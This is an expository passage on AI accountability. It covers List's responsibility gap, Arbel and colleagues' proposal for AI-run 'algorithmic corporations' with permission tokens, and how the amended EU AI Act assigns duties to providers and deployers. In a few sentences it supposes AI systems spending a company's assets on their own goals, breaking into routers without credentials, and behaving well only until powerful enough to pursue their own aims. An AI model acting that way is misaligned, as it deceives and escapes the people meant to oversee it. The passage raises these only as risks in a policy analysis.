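Tests will miss some faults, so there also has to be someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap. He thinks an AI system could cause one even if its designers, owners and operators had all been careful.

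One could close the gap by holding the company or the AI system itself responsible. But it does not follow from the existence of a gap that there is anything to fill it. A hurricane can do terrible damage without being responsible for it. List therefore gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- *Moral agency:* the agent can judge what is right and wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
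- *Knowledge:* it has the information it needs to judge its options, or reasonable access to it.
- *Control:* it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems meet these conditions or legal representatives take responsibility for them. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes, and his examples include medicine, finance and warfare. Assets or insurance would have to be available to pay fines and compensation. Where it is unrealistic to make the system a responsible agent, he suggests that strict liability may be appropriate, so that its owner or operator pays for any harm even when not at fault. He also supports fitting AI systems with a recorder like an aircraft's, so that investigators can reconstruct how a decision came about.

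The first route is difficult to apply to a system with several models. In Nadia's shop, the planner might be able to judge that misleading the baker is wrong, the forecaster might hold the figures that make a letter misleading, and the router might control whether the letter goes out. Each of the three conditions is then met somewhere in the system, but no component meets them all. The system as a whole meets them only if the figures reach the planner in time and the planner's judgement can stop the letter. A regulator would have to test the assembled system to find out whether this happens. Asking the planner about ethics could not establish moral agency, because List requires an agent to respond to its judgements as well as make them, and a model can answer a questionnaire well but act differently in a scaffold.

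Transferring responsibility to a person avoids this difficulty. List thinks that people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. He adds that people often help to *constitute* a group agent, whereas they typically only *cause* an AI system to exist and run. If that is right, Nadia is not part of her ordering system, but she can still be responsible for it because she authorised it. A junior clerk, by contrast, may help to constitute a company without being responsible for its decisions. Responsibility therefore depends on the role someone played, whether or not they are part of the agent.

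### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a legal person that AIs would run and people would own. It would connect AI systems to people and give the systems something to lose. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register would record its owners.

The A-corp would act through a digital certificate. The owner would give an AI manager a secret key, and the manager could issue tokens with narrower permissions. In the story of the household with slow internet, one copy of Claude might receive a token to inspect network settings but not change them, and another might receive a token to spend up to $100. GPT-7 could read the settings to give advice. A bank would check the token against the register before accepting a payment, without needing to work out whether today's Claude is the same agent as yesterday's.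 Every signed action would be traceable to the A-corp and its owner.

An A-corp could not escape liability by saying that one of its AIs had exceeded its instructions, because any action with a valid token would count as the A-corp's own. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners, who would normally lose only what they had invested. Courts could reach an owner's other assets if, for example, the owner had used the A-corp to hide fraud or given it too little capital.

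The trail from each action to an owner would provide thin identity. Thick identity requires sorting AIs by their goals, and for this Arbel and colleagues rely on AIs needing money and computing power to act. If a manager gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals, the AI may spend the A-corp's assets on those goals, or the A-corp may lose them in a lawsuit. Managers therefore have reason to trust only AIs that share their goals and to give others small, well-defined jobs. Managers will make mistakes, but A-corps whose managers make bad ones will run out of money. Arbel and colleagues predict that the surviving A-corps will mostly behave like agents with coherent goals, even though nobody has determined what goals their AIs have.

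The prediction is plausible where bad management is expensive. It is less plausible for a rich A-corp with little competition, which could tolerate conflicting goals for years, as some human companies do. Selection would also favour coherent goals whether or not they were good. An A-corp devoted to an undetected fraud could be very coherent and very profitable. Registering an A-corp would not make it an agent, just as Sam's two companies did not give him two extra minds. If an A-corp does become an agent, it will be because of how its AIs work together.

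The trail also has a gap, because the neighbours' routers accepted default passwords and did not require a token, so an AI could still have broken in without signing anything. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary checks will not be enough, partly because accidents happen between strangers and some businesses prefer not to know who they are dealing with. They want the law eventually to require AI agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them. Such a law would help more with banks and shops than with badly secured routers.

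They reply to three objections. One is that they treat AIs like people. They answer that penalties only need to change what a goal-directed system does, whether or not it feels anything. This is a good reply as long as the system detects the penalty and takes it into account.

A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to do what it wants, and that an A-corp would help it acquire the resources to reach that point. Arbel and colleagues answer that AIs would try to acquire resources anyway, and that A-corps would make this visible and let courts confiscate the assets. AIs with a legal way to prosper would have less reason to act against people, and other A-corps that benefited from the legal order would have reason to defend it. But confiscation deters an AI only while it needs assets that a court can take, and the worry is about an AI that behaves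 well until it no longer needs them.

The remaining objection is that A-corps could end up owning much of the economy and leave people with little power. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to someone in any case, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that governments can tax A-corps and restrict what they do. This reply assumes that voters would still control their governments after most wealth had passed to A-corps, but the objection is partly that they might not.

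### Models, systems and purposes in EU law

No country has A-corps, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 already divides duties between the people who make AI and the people who use it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), the changes are targeted and keep the Act's core requirements.

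The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, in which Article 2 covers providers of AI systems and, separately, providers of general-purpose AI models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, notes that the first draft did not cover general-purpose AI models.

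Suppose Nadia opens a branch in Dublin. The company that trained the planner's weights is the provider of a general-purpose model. The company that built the scaffold and sells the finished ordering product is the provider of an AI system. Nadia, who uses it, is a deployer. These three parties roughly match the three places for oversight, since each controls something the others can't easily change.

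Many of the duties depend on what a system is for. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions that the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents specify. Some purposes, such as selecting job applicants, make a system high-risk and bring much stricter duties, but ordering bread does not. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

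The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. The amendments delayed them by 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment and by 12 months for AI in certain regulated products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028. The duties on providers of general-purpose models already apply, and Steptoe notes that the amendments did not postpone them.

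A user can also take on a provider's duties. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act GPAI Models* (2026), a guide written before the amendments, says this happens under Article 25 when a deployer exercises certain kinds of control over a general-purpose model. As adopted in 2024, the article is more specific and concerns high-risk *systems*. Someone becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting their own name on it, substantially modifying it, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

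If Nadia tells her system to rank the people who apply to work in the Dublin shop, she may therefore become its provider for the purposes of the high-risk rules, even though she has only added a sentence to the prompt and hasn't touched the weights or the router. Under Article 25, the company that sold the product then ceases to be the provider of "that specific AI system", which implies that the same system continues and that the duties move to Nadia. The rule doesn't settle whether direction helps to make a system what it is, because someone who thinks a new purpose makes a new agent could accept it, and so could someone who thinks that only the components matter.

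The rule on substantial modification depends mainly on whether the change was unplanned and either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. This test differs from the philosophical question it resembles, which is when a changed system stops being the old one. Replacing all three models in Nadia's system might leave the same agent in place and still be a good reason to assess the system again.

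Hyland and colleagues are only partly right to suggest that the Act may favour specialised components, because its heaviest obligations fall on broad general-purpose models. A general-purpose model given a narrow job is still a general-purpose model, so its developer's duties remain. And a small program that only ranks job applicants can be high-risk because of that purpose.

The Act therefore needs some boundaries, but it can base them on what a company sells and the product's stated purpose, without settling whether the product is one agent or four, or whether Nadia is one of its constituents. It mostly assigns duties to people who can influence the outcome. That test alone would include too many people, such as the baker, who influences the orders by raising prices. The Act therefore singles out those who supply the system, modify it or decide how to use it.

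This approach works less well when the harm comes from many systems together. Suppose a thousand shops use separate ordering systems that exchange recommendations, and all of them gradually stop buying from small bakeries, much as copies in the naming game drift towards one word. Each system might pass its own tests. Nobody sold the thousand systems as a single system, so the population has no provider. Regulators would have to find someone who could change the result, though they could do this without deciding whether the population is a group agent. If all the systems run on the same model, its developer is an obvious candidate. If they don't, the operator of the channel they use to exchange recommendations may be a better one.
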